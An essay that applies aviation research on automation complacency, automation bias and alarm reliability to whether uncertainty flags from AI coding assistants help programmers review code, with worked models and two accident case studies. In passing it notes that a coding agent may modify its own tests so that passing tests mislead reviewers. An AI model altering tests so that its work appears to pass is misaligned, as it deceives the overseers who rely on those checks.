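# Automation complacency in aviation, and whether flagging uncertain choices reduces over-reliance on AI coding assistants

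## Complacency, automation bias and flagged uncertainty: the terms and the question

Automation complacency occurs when a person monitors an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants, and so misses its failures or notices them late. The idea comes from aviation, where researchers have discussed it since the 1970s, and they have since tested it on pilots, air traffic controllers and process operators. Programmers now do a similar job, because AI coding assistants write much of their code and checking it is a growing part of their work. One proposed remedy for careless checking is a flag, meaning any sign from the assistant that a particular choice is uncertain.

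Whether flagging uncertain choices reduces over-reliance depends largely on how it affects the programmer's checking of unflagged code. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to add a "forgot my password" link to an online shop. The request is one sentence long, so the assistant has to make perhaps twenty choices itself, such as how long the emailed link stays valid, where to store it, and what to show when someone types an unknown address. It delivers the change with three of these choices marked as uncertain. The programmer reviews those three and corrects one. But one of the other seventeen is also wrong. The link keeps working after its first use, so anyone who later finds the old email can take over the account. The assistant's tests still pass because each of them uses the link only once.

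Would the programmer have found that mistake if the assistant had flagged nothing? The flags may remind the programmer that the assistant can be wrong, and so prompt a closer review of the whole change. Or the programmer may check only the flagged choices and assume the other seventeen are correct.

### Automation complacency

In April 1976 NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others about events they think endangered a flight. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) counted 1,464 reports in the first three months and identified growing automation as a source of human problems whose dangers "may not be fully understood". According to *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002),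 the system's coding manual defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981 the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener defined it more briefly as a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion". He had noticed how often the word appeared in incident reports and accident analyses, and proposed that researchers start studying complacency itself so that they could develop countermeasures.

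Both definitions describe a state of mind, which is hard to measure. Two decades after Wiener's proposal, Prinzel still found little consensus on what complacency is or how to detect it. Some critics would drop the word. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, explains that they regard it as a folk model, which replaces one broad term with another without breaking either into parts and leaves people with the illusion that they understand the risk. The explanation easily becomes circular, because the pilot's failure to notice a fault is both what complacency is supposed to explain and the evidence that the pilot was complacent.

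In their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey extracted three features that make the idea of complacency more usable and can be observed without knowing what a person is thinking. The person is monitoring an automated system, does so less than some standard requires, and performs visibly worse as a result.

It does need a standard for how much checking is enough, though, and a missed failure doesn't by itself show that someone checked too little. Billings and colleagues include a case from May 1976 in which radar data processing failed for five minutes at the air traffic control centre in Miami. The indication that the display was frozen also failed, so the controllers' screens looked normal. A controller who never looked away might well have missed the failure. The standard is even harder to set for code, since hardly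 anyone thinks a programmer should study every generated line with equal care. Researchers can instead compare how much similar programmers check the same code when one thing about the situation changes, such as whether flags are present.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. All three findings are a concern for software, where the supervisor is often an experienced engineer who is also working on several other things. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites the finding that busy people monitor automation less well when it discusses how carefully developers read an agent's permission requests.

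### Automation bias

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied a related problem, which they called automation bias: using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, someone fails to act on a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, someone follows the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it.

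Complacency is a lapse in monitoring a system that acts by itself, such as when a pilot checks the altimeter too seldom while the autopilot holds the altitude. Automation bias is a lapse in making a decision with an aid that only gives information. For example, a pilot with this bias concludes from a dark warning panel that nothing is on fire.

A coding assistant that flags uncertain choices blurs the line between complacency and automation bias, because the programmer has to monitor its work and also gets advice from it on where to look. A programmer who misses the reusable password link because the assistant didn't flag it has both monitored too little and made an omission error. It would be a commission error if the programmer left the code unchanged because the assistant said the shop's mail service already blocks repeated requests, when the service's documentation shows that it doesn't.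 Parasuraman and Manzey had already concluded from the older experiments that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

Writers on AI policy often use "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term to mean the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. A plainer name for this wider problem is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy justifies, whatever the reason.

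### Code completion tools and coding agents

Two kinds of coding assistant put programmers in rather different positions. One kind, the code completion tool, suggests the next stretch of code as the programmer types. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes the inline suggestions of its Copilot assistant as autocomplete-style. The programmer sees each suggestion as it appears and has to accept it before it enters the program.

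A coding agent takes on a whole task. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the company's agent can research a repository (a project's store of code), write a plan, change code on a separate branch, run automated tests and open a pull request, which is a proposed change for someone to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a loop in which a model proposes an action, surrounding software carries it out with tools and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model submits the task or something ends the run. According to GitHub, the loop in Copilot's agent mode consists of editing files, running the tests, reading the failures and fixing them until every test passes.

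The twenty choices in the password example arise inside this loop. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out that an agent has to infer whatever the request left open. The agent may also modify its own tests. Passing tests are therefore weaker evidence than they look. The faults that matter most here are silent defects, which occur in code that passes the checks the programmer can see. In a survey of 21 experienced agent users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review among their leading concerns.

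A completion tool presents its choices to the programmer one at a time, whereas an agent presents them together, after they have been made, in code the programmer did not write. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that this leaves developers mentally distant from what they must review. They also have to review the code again after every correction, because the agent may have changed other parts while fixing the problem they pointed out. *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that an agent's actions, such as installing a package or opening a file, also need checking and may leave no trace in the finished code.

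### Three forms of flag

The most literal kind of flag highlights the words or lines of code where the assistant's uncertainty is highest. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites evidence that displaying uncertainty changes how programmers inspect generated code. It also notes that the tools give programmers few signals for validating output.

A flag can also be a written remark, such as a note beside the change saying that the link's one-hour lifetime is a guess. Copilot's pull request summaries come close to this. They list the changes and, according to GitHub, what a reviewer should focus on. Advice on where to look is not an admission of doubt, but a hurried reader may well treat the two alike.

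The remaining form is a question before acting, where the agent stops and asks how long the link should last. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Anthropic had its model Claude sort half a million stops by reason, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% to get approval before an action. Many of the other stops, such as requests for a missing password or access right, have little to do with doubt about a choice, so a count of stops overstates the number of flags. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask needless questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

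A programmer can scroll past a highlight or a remark, but a question holds up the work until someone answers it. This makes questions harder to ignore but also more disruptive. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred an agent that checks in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Questions also complicate measurement, because a right answer keeps the mistake out of the code and leaves no flagged error to catch. Researchers can still examine the choices the agent made without asking.

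### Three outcomes and the test between them

Programmers could respond to flags in three ways that matter here. They might ignore the flags, which would then have no effect. They might instead look harder at what the assistant flagged. That is restored vigilance if they still catch unflagged errors at least as often as they would without flags, and shifted trust if they catch them less often. Researchers who study alarms use the related terms compliance, which means acting on a warning, and reliance, which means taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well.

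A hypothetical example shows what an experiment has to measure. Suppose a large batch of generated code contains 100 errors, and the assistant flags 60 of them. Programmers who see no flags catch 30% of those 60 errors and 30% of the other 40.

| | Of the 60 errors the assistant can flag, programmers catch | Of the 40 it cannot, programmers catch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code, flags hidden | 18 | 12 | 30 |
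| Restored vigilance | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| Shifted trust | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| No effect | 18 | 12 | 30 |

An experimenter who counts only flagged errors sees the number caught rise from 18 to 48 in both the second and third rows. This rise rules out the last row, because programmers must have noticed the flags, but the experimenter needs the 40 errors without flags to distinguish restored vigilance from shifted trust. Programmers catch 14 of those if vigilance is restored and 4 if trust has shifted, compared with 12 when nobody sees a flag.

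The total is not a safe substitute, because it also rises under shifted trust if the flags mark enough of the errors. If *s* is the share of all errors that the flags mark (their sensitivity), *b* is the rate at which programmers catch errors without flags, and *f* and *u* are the rates at which they catch flagged and unflagged errors with flags, then programmers with flags catch a share *sf* + (1 − *s*)*u* of all errors. This exceeds *b* only if *s* is greater than (*b* − *u*)/(*f* − *u*). With the rates in the shifted-trust row, the threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If an assistant flagged 20 of the 100 errors instead of 60, programmers would catch 24 errors, compared with 30 without flags, even though they caught 80% of the flagged ones. Shifted trust can therefore increase or decrease the total number of errors caught, and researchers cannot tell which from a study that plants no unflagged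 errors.

Skitka based a simulated cockpit experiment on this logic. Eighty students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six, while students with it missed 2.44. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so looking only at the totals would favor the aid and miss this loss. The students estimated the aid's reliability in announcing events at 81%, when it was actually 94%, so people can evidently rely on a machine they consider fairly unreliable.

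Both groups faced the same six events. A study of flags in coding assistants likewise has to compare programmers who see the flags with programmers who do not, on identical errors. Giving everyone flags and comparing how often they catch flagged and unflagged errors would not isolate the effect of the flags, because the errors an assistant fails to flag may be subtler, and programmers might have missed them anyway.

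A drop in vigilance would be harder to detect in programmers than in Skitka's students. Her comparison group had no aid and missed almost nothing, so a drop would have been easy to see. The comparison group for flags is programmers who use the same assistant with its flags hidden, and complacency may already have reduced their checking. If they catch only one silent defect in ten, flags can hardly lower that rate much, so a small experiment that finds no difference on unflagged errors would be weak evidence that trust has not shifted.

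## What theory predicts a flag will do to checking

A flag on an AI coding assistant's choice works much like a smoke alarm. It marks most errors, misses a few, and sometimes marks a choice that is correct. Psychologists and engineers have studied alarms for decades, and their theory can be used to predict when flags will help a programmer and when they will do harm.

### Flags as an alarm

Such an alarm has a sensitivity, which is the share of all errors that it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct choices that it flags. Programmers notice what share of the flags turn out to mark real errors, but they don't see either rate directly. The share they notice depends on both rates and on how common errors are.

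Suppose an assistant makes 100 choices and gets 10 of them wrong. It flags 70% of its errors (its sensitivity) and 10% of its correct choices (its false-alarm rate), so it flags 7 errors and 9 correct choices. Only 7 of the 16 flags (44%) mark a real error, because correct choices are so much more common than errors. Of the 84 choices without a flag, 3 are wrong.

Assume that a check always finds an error if there is one. A programmer who sees no flags and checks 60 of the 100 choices will catch 6 errors on average. The table compares this programmer with one who sees flags and checks every flagged choice. It also includes a weaker assistant, with a sensitivity of 40% and the same false-alarm rate, whose 13 flags mark 4 of the errors.

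| Sensitivity of the flags | What the programmer checks | Checks made | Errors caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 60% of everything | 60 | 6.0 |
| 70% | All 16 flagged choices and 44 of the 84 others | 60 | 8.6 |
| 70% | All 16 flagged choices and 10% of the others | 24 | 7.3 |
| 40% | All 13 flagged choices and 47 of the 87 others | 60 | 7.2 |
| 40% | All 13 flagged choices and 10% of the others | 22 | 4.6 |

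Even the weaker flags help a programmer who still makes 60 checks. The same is true of any flags whose sensitivity is higher than their false-alarm rate, because a flagged choice is then more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one, so checking it instead is more likely to find an error. If a programmer who checks flagged choices first catches fewer errors with such flags, it is because they make fewer checks in total. With the weaker flags and little other checking, the number of checks drops from 60 to 22.

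Some of the fall in unflagged checking can happen without any change in trust. The programmer who has time for 60 checks and spends 16 on flagged choices has 44 left for the other 84, and so checks 52% of them instead of 60%. The definition used here counts this as shifted trust, even though the cause is lack of time. Keeping unflagged checking at 60% would take about 66 checks in total. An experiment with a fixed time limit could therefore find that people catch slightly fewer unflagged errors for reasons unrelated to complacency.

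### The condition for flags to help

As long as every check succeeds, the earlier formula for the share of errors caught also works with checking rates. Let *s* again be the sensitivity, *c_f* and *c_u* the shares of flagged and unflagged choices that the programmer checks, and *c_0* the share the programmer would check without flags. Flags increase the number of errors caught when

*s* · *c_f* + (1 − *s*) · *c_u* > *c_0*.

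If checks found only 80% of errors, flagged or not, both sides would shrink by the same factor and the condition would not change.

The trade is easier to see after a little rearranging:

*s* · (*c_f* − *c_0*) > (1 − *s*) · (*c_0* − *c_u*).

The left side is what the programmer gains on flagged errors, and the right side is what the programmer loses on unflagged ones. If sensitivity is 70% and the programmer checks only 10% of unflagged choices, the gain is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the loss is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the programmer catches 1.3 more errors in every 10. The total rises even though the programmer now trusts unflagged choices almost completely and catches an average of only 0.3 of the 3 unflagged errors, down from 1.8. If sensitivity is 40%, the gain is 0.16 and the loss is 0.30. Flags with that sensitivity help only if the programmer keeps checking more than a third of the unflagged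 choices.

The result also depends on how carefully people check without flags, so flags that harm a careful reviewer can still help a careless one. A programmer who would otherwise check only 20% of the code catches 2 errors out of 10 without flags and 4.6 with the weaker flags, even if they then check only 10% of the unflagged code.

The false-alarm rate matters, although it isn't part of the condition, because needless flags take time and may teach programmers to skip flags altogether. In the example with 70% sensitivity, a programmer who checks only 80% of the flagged choices and 10% of the rest catches 5.9 errors, slightly fewer than with no flags.

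Much the same model exists for breast-cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-ray images and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote the specialist's chance of missing a cancer as a weighted average of the miss rates for cancers the software marked and cancers it didn't. They then separated easy cancers from difficult ones, using invented but realistic numbers. In this example, specialists missed 14% of the easy cancers that the software marked and 18% of those it didn't, so the marks made little difference. For difficult cancers, the miss rates were 40% with a mark and 90% without one.

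Suppose the software's makers can cut its own misses tenfold, but only for one kind of cancer. Improving it on the easy kind, nine-tenths of the cancers in this example, lowers the specialists' overall miss rate from 18.9% to 18.7%, while improving it on the rare difficult kind lowers the rate to 17.1%. A single figure for sensitivity may not show this difference. Similarly, if an assistant's flags mostly mark errors that a programmer would have spotted anyway, they will do little good however many they mark, and any loss of attention elsewhere will be more likely to outweigh that benefit.

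Strigini and colleagues also warned against assuming that people's behavior stays the same as software improves, because specialists may become less attentive as they come to depend on it. For flags, this means that raising *s* may lower *c_u*. An estimate of the benefit of better flags is therefore probably too optimistic if it assumes that checking rates won't change.

### When the unflagged errors cost more

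The condition counts every error the same, and errors in code differ enormously in what they cost. If an unflagged error does *k* times as much damage as a flagged one, the loss on the right-hand side grows by that factor, and flags reduce the total damage only when

*s* · (*c_f* − *c_0*) > *k* · (1 − *s*) · (*c_0* − *c_u*).

In the case where the programmer caught 7.3 errors instead of 6, this becomes 0.28 > 0.15*k*. If an unflagged error does more than about 1.9 times as much damage as a flagged one, the flags increase the total damage, even though the programmer catches more errors.

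A factor of two isn't much. In the password example, the assistant may well flag the link's lifetime, which the request obviously left open, but a badly chosen lifetime is mostly a nuisance, whereas the reusable link lets a stranger into a customer's account. Some of the worst errors probably come from choices the assistant didn't identify as uncertain, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

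Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, made the same point about warning software in general. A tool can reduce errors on common cases but add a few on rare and difficult cases, and it does more harm than good if the added errors are serious enough. It can also reduce average risk while shifting risk from one group of patients to another. Someone deciding whether to switch flags on would need to know which errors programmers miss when using them, as well as how many.

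### Compliance and reliance

So far we have taken the checking rates as given, but people set them partly in response to the flags. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with a warning from reliance on the absence of one. He had suggested the distinction in an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), where people didn't make the best use of a warning system, whether or not its warnings were valid. For a programmer, compliance raises *c_f* and reliance lowers *c_u*.

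False alarms should affect how seriously a programmer takes flags, and missed errors should affect how readily they skip unflagged choices. In the main example, 44% of flags mark a real error, and 81 of the 84 unflagged choices, or 96%, are right. If the false-alarm rate doubles to 20%, only 28% of flags mark a real error, but 96% of unflagged choices are still right. A programmer who went by these shares would take flags less seriously and go on skipping unflagged code. If sensitivity falls to 40%, so that the assistant misses more errors, the share of unflagged choices that are wrong nearly doubles, from 3.6% to 6.9%, and the programmer should check more of them.

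People don't keep compliance and reliance fully separate. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment in which 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no help, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alert never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

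Misses affected only reliance. Students whose alert missed most failures watched the gauge themselves and overlooked only 5% of the failures that the alert missed. When the alert did go off, they responded as quickly as students with the perfect alert, in about 0.4 seconds. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance. Students who got them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alert, while students with no alert responded to failures in 0.91 seconds. Students who got false alarms also followed the target worse than students with the perfect alert, even while their alert was silent, evidently because they kept looking at the gauge even though this alert never missed a failure.

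*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking study of simulated drone flights by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. As Dixon and colleagues describe it, frequent false alarms drew people's eyes toward the gauges and away from their other tasks. They suggest this happens because people easily notice false alarms but may never discover misses. People who keep noticing mistakes may decide that the whole system is poor, without distinguishing between the two kinds of mistake. Alternatively, the additional alerts may simply interrupt people more, or people may look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alert faster, although in this experiment they judged it more slowly.

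If programmers react like these students, needless flags could keep them from trusting unflagged code too much. Someone who keeps finding nothing wrong with flagged code may conclude that the flags are a poor guide to where the errors are, and read everything. Accurate flags would then reduce checking of unflagged code the most.

But false alarms also use up the time people need to check everything else. Alberdi and colleagues count this among the ways warning software can make people miss things even when they don't trust it. They add that a correct warning surrounded by obviously false ones may lose its credibility. An assistant that flags anything slightly doubtful might reach a sensitivity of 90% with a false-alarm rate of 30%. It would then produce 36 flags, 9 of them on real errors. A patient programmer who checks every flag would catch those 9 errors before looking at anything else.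 One who has grown tired of the flags, and checks half the flagged choices and 10% of the rest, would catch 4.6 on average, which is fewer than with no flags.

The gauge experiment is weak evidence about which of these effects would be stronger in programming, because its error rates were extreme. Most people would not tolerate an alert that goes off in 80% of safe trials or misses 80% of failures. The students also saw the screen flash green or red after every trial, so they learned at once whether they had been right. A programmer who skips over an unflagged defect may not find out for months. False alarms would therefore be at least as easy to notice in code as in the experiment, but misses would be much harder to notice. A programmer who trusts unflagged code too much would get little feedback to correct the habit.

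### Why unflagged checking might fall

Psychologists disagree about why people check reliable machines less, and their explanations imply different effects for flags. The most charitable explanation is that checking less is often right. Neville Moray, who studied how operators divide their attention, argued that a person monitoring several things should look most often at those that change quickly or would be serious to miss. A very reliable system needs only an occasional look, and a person who misses a failure between looks has done nothing wrong. To call someone complacent, a researcher would have to show that the person looked less often than the best strategy requires, and Moray objected that the standard 1993 monitoring experiment had not shown this. Alberdi and colleagues also cite his complaint that to talk of complacency is to blame operators for what are often faults in the tool's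 design.

The same reasoning applies to flags. Suppose a check takes one minute and each missed error adds 20 minutes of work later. Without flags, each choice has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a check saves 2 minutes on average. The programmer should therefore check all 100 choices, and will catch all 10 errors. With the flags from the main example, checking an unflagged choice saves only about 0.7 minutes on average, which is less than the check takes. The programmer should now check only the 16 flagged choices. This misses 3 errors, which add 60 minutes of work later, but it saves 84 minutes of checking. Trusting every unflagged choice is therefore the right decision, even though the programmer catches fewer errors.

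If programmers behave like this, how much less they check unflagged code should depend on the stakes. In the example, checking unflagged code becomes worthwhile again once an error does harm equivalent to losing more than 28 minutes, so people should still read the payment code even when none of it is flagged. They should also check more as soon as they learn that the flags are less sensitive than they thought. The account is weakest in assuming that programmers have a fair idea of the assistant's error rate, even though silent defects hide part of it, and that they give proper weight to harm that may fall on the shop's customers rather than on themselves.

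The best strategy is harder to identify than it looks, even in a simple setting. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates it for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, contrary to what Moray's argument might suggest. When applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constantly and highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties in monitoring it than others did, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made it less efficient.

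In their review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model that relies less on calculation. In it, experience with a reliable and consistent system, together with a person's general attitude to technology, makes the person inclined to give the system less attention. Whether their attention shifts depends on the circumstances, above all on how many other tasks need it. The person may stop looking at the underlying information, or may look at it without taking it in. Each period without trouble then strengthens the tendency, and an obvious failure weakens it.

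This implies that flags would change checking gradually. Programmers should check unflagged code almost normally in the first week, less as the flags prove useful, and more again for a while after finding a serious unflagged error. Checking should fall most among people doing several tasks at once, and might not fall at all among people with nothing else to do. A short experiment with a single task could easily miss the effect. So could one that records only which files people open, because a programmer may scroll through unflagged code without really reading it.

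Alberdi and colleagues describe another change that such records would miss. People may examine an unflagged case just as closely as before but want stronger evidence before they act on it. A programmer might see that the link has no check for earlier use, find this slightly odd, and let it pass, assuming the assistant would have flagged a real problem. In the worked example every check finds the error, but here programmers would catch fewer unflagged errors even though *c_u* stayed the same. Experimenters therefore have good reason to count errors as well as checks.

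Another explanation is that people make the least effort that seems acceptable. Skitka and Mosier used this idea, known in psychology as the "cognitive miser" view, to explain automation bias. Unlike in Moray's account, people don't weigh the effort saved against the likely loss. A list of flags is a convenient substitute for reading a long change because it turns an open-ended job into one with a clear end. If this explanation is right, checking of unflagged code should drop quickly, in important code as well as trivial code, and even among people with time to spare. Telling programmers that the flags miss 60% of errors would do little to prevent this, and making unflagged code easier to check should help more.

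Wickens and Dixon, cited by Alberdi and colleagues, take a view between these two. They think that operators often know a diagnostic aid is unreliable and choose to depend on it anyway, to save their attention for other work. This would look like laziness to an observer who sees only the neglected task. An experimenter could tell the difference by giving programmers nothing else to do, since those who were saving their attention should then go back to checking the unflagged code.

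The remaining explanation is that people treat the machine as a colleague. People often work less hard on a shared task than on one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and they feel less responsible for the result. According to Alberdi and colleagues, the mere availability of a computer aid may have this effect, even on someone who doesn't trust it. In their study of breast-cancer screening, specialists who said they mistrusted the software still showed signs of automation bias. If the same happens to programmers, a questionnaire about trust won't detect it, and the accuracy of the flags will matter less than the belief that something else is also looking for errors. Making one named person answerable for the whole code change should counteract the effect.

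An experiment can separate this last account from the others by having some programmers review a change with the flagging feature on but nothing flagged, and others review the same change without the feature. Neither group has any flags to spend time on. If responsibility is diffuse, the first group should check less than the second, even after the experimenter tells them that the feature rarely works. A programmer who follows Moray's reasoning would heed that warning and check almost as much as someone without the feature.

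## Accident reports: machines that signalled trouble and people who missed it

The calculations so far assume that people see a flag before deciding whether to act on it. In June 1995, a navigation receiver on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* displayed a warning for nearly a day and a half. The officers used the screen it appeared on for their hourly position checks, but none of them noticed it. The ship ran aground off Massachusetts with 1,509 people aboard. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

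### The Royal Majesty

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the accident to the ship's GPS receiver, whose antenna cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, and about 52 minutes later the cable came loose from its connector. Reception returned briefly and then failed permanently. The investigators could not establish why the cable came loose, but someone may have tripped over it or damaged it during maintenance.

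Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates, so it no longer corrected for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west-southwest. The receiver signalled the change in four ways.

| Signal from the receiver | Why it had no effect |
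|---|---|
| A series of chirps like a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in all | The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officers probably couldn't hear it |
| The letters "SOL" (no valid satellite position) and "DR" (dead reckoning), displayed continuously | The letters were very small, and nobody noticed them |
| A mark in the data stream that the position was invalid | The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the mark |
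| A switch that could set off an external alarm | The installer had not connected an alarm |

The letters were the only lasting sign the officers could have noticed. The officer on watch copied the ship's coordinates from the receiver onto a chart every hour, so if the officers kept to this routine, they looked at the display more than thirty times. They all testified that they had not seen the letters, although they had seen them on earlier occasions and knew what they meant. The NTSB says the problem went undetected for more than 34 hours, but the times it reports, from 12:52 to the grounding at 22:25 the next day, are about 33 and a half hours apart.

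The officers may have learned to pay the letters little attention, because GPS reception had often dropped out for a few minutes and the letters had appeared each time. On those occasions they usually had a much louder alarm to go by. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded this alarm when the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 meters. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two estimates agreed, so the alarm stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

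The officers probably took that silence as a sign that the GPS was working, which alarm researchers call reliance. The NTSB connects it with what Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry called "primary/backup inversion" in 1980, in which people depend on a backup alarm and stop looking at the instrument it is supposed to back up. The tests in the password example could miss the reusable link for a similar reason, if the agent based them on the same wrong assumption as the code.

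Several independent sources could have exposed the error. The ship had a second position receiver, a Loran-C set, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the grounding site. Two officers testified that they sometimes compared it with the GPS, and one remembered a difference of only about a mile a few hours before the grounding. The second officer, who was in charge when the ship grounded, treated the Loran-C as a backup. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The hourly plots used the GPS coordinates, so they could not reveal an error in them. The depth alarm was still at its harbor setting of zero, and the usual setting of 3 meters would have given up to 40 minutes' warning.

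On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, but glare kept him from identifying it by eye, and the electronic map showed the ship on course. The second officer then took over the watch. Nearly two hours before the grounding, lookouts told him of red lights high above the water. He acknowledged the report but took no action. He never saw the next buoy, but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also took no action when a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead shortly before the grounding.

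A weak flag achieved nothing in this case. In the notation of the earlier condition, people check flagged choices no more than they would without flags (*c_f* = *c_0*), so nothing offsets any drop in their checking of other choices. The officers' false sense of security came mostly from the loud alarm, which they knew and trusted. A programmer who knows that an assistant marks uncertain choices, but overlooks a pale highlight, is in a similar position and might be better off without the feature.

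The NTSB believed that a continuous alarm, which someone had to switch off, would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. That seems likely, since the same crew had coped with earlier dropouts when the loud alarm sounded, although the radar map also jumped about then. This is a point in favor of a coding agent that stops and asks, because the programmer has to respond before work can continue. But people can answer a question or silence an alarm without understanding what prompted it.

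### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France flight 447 quickly noticed that something was wrong. On June 1, 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, the autopilot disconnected with a visual warning and a loud "cavalry charge" sound. The copilot at the controls immediately took over, and eleven seconds after the disconnection the other copilot said that they had lost the speeds.

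Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which gives pitch and thrust settings to fly by while the crew looks for the fault. The airplane's computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but no message on the cockpit display identified this problem. The pilots saw only a changing list of its consequences, including the loss of automatic thrust and of some flight control protections. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought could make a crew fear they were flying too fast.

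The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the airplane climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall", began to sound and continued without a break for 54 seconds. No pilot ever mentioned it. They may not have picked it out, because an altitude alert had been sounding for most of the time since the disconnection. Or the copilot at the controls may have heard it and not believed it, since he seems to have thought the airplane was going too fast. Less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, the airplane hit the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

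The stall warning was also misleading when it stopped. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers were designed to reject the readings that triggered the warning, so it went silent while the airplane was deep in the stall. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. A coding tool could create the same ambiguity if it left code unmarked both when it rated the code as safe and when it could not calculate a confidence score.

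The *Royal Majesty*'s officers knew what the signal meant but failed to notice it. The pilots noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they never understood why. A louder disconnection warning would not have helped them, though a message that the airspeed readings disagreed might have. An assistant that highlights a line of code without giving a reason leaves the programmer with a similar problem. If it highlights the line that looks up an emailed password link, for example, the programmer might check that the lookup works and move on. A comment that nothing cancels the link after its first use would tell them what to look for.

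The comparison has limits, because a programmer has far more time than a pilot and can usually ask the assistant what it meant. The BEA's comparison with reports from seventeen flights that had met similar conditions also suggests that missing explanations were not the only problem. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyze and rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many of them thought that the stall warning made no sense. Yet crews in such events had mostly held a normal cruising attitude or descended, and had stayed close to their flight path. Poor understanding was therefore common, and it became fatal when combined with control inputs that most other crews did not make.

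### Whether complacency is a cause or a label

People in aviation often blame accidents on complacency. In 1981 Wiener described a survey of 100 experienced airline captains, more than half of whom called it a leading factor in accidents. Ken Funk and colleagues, who collected evidence on the problems of cockpit automation in 1999, placed it among the top five contributing factors. These figures reflect how readily people give this explanation and do not measure how often it is correct. The official statements of cause for the two accidents above do not use the word "complacency". The NTSB blamed the *Royal Majesty*'s grounding on the officers' "overreliance" on automation, but also on their training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told.

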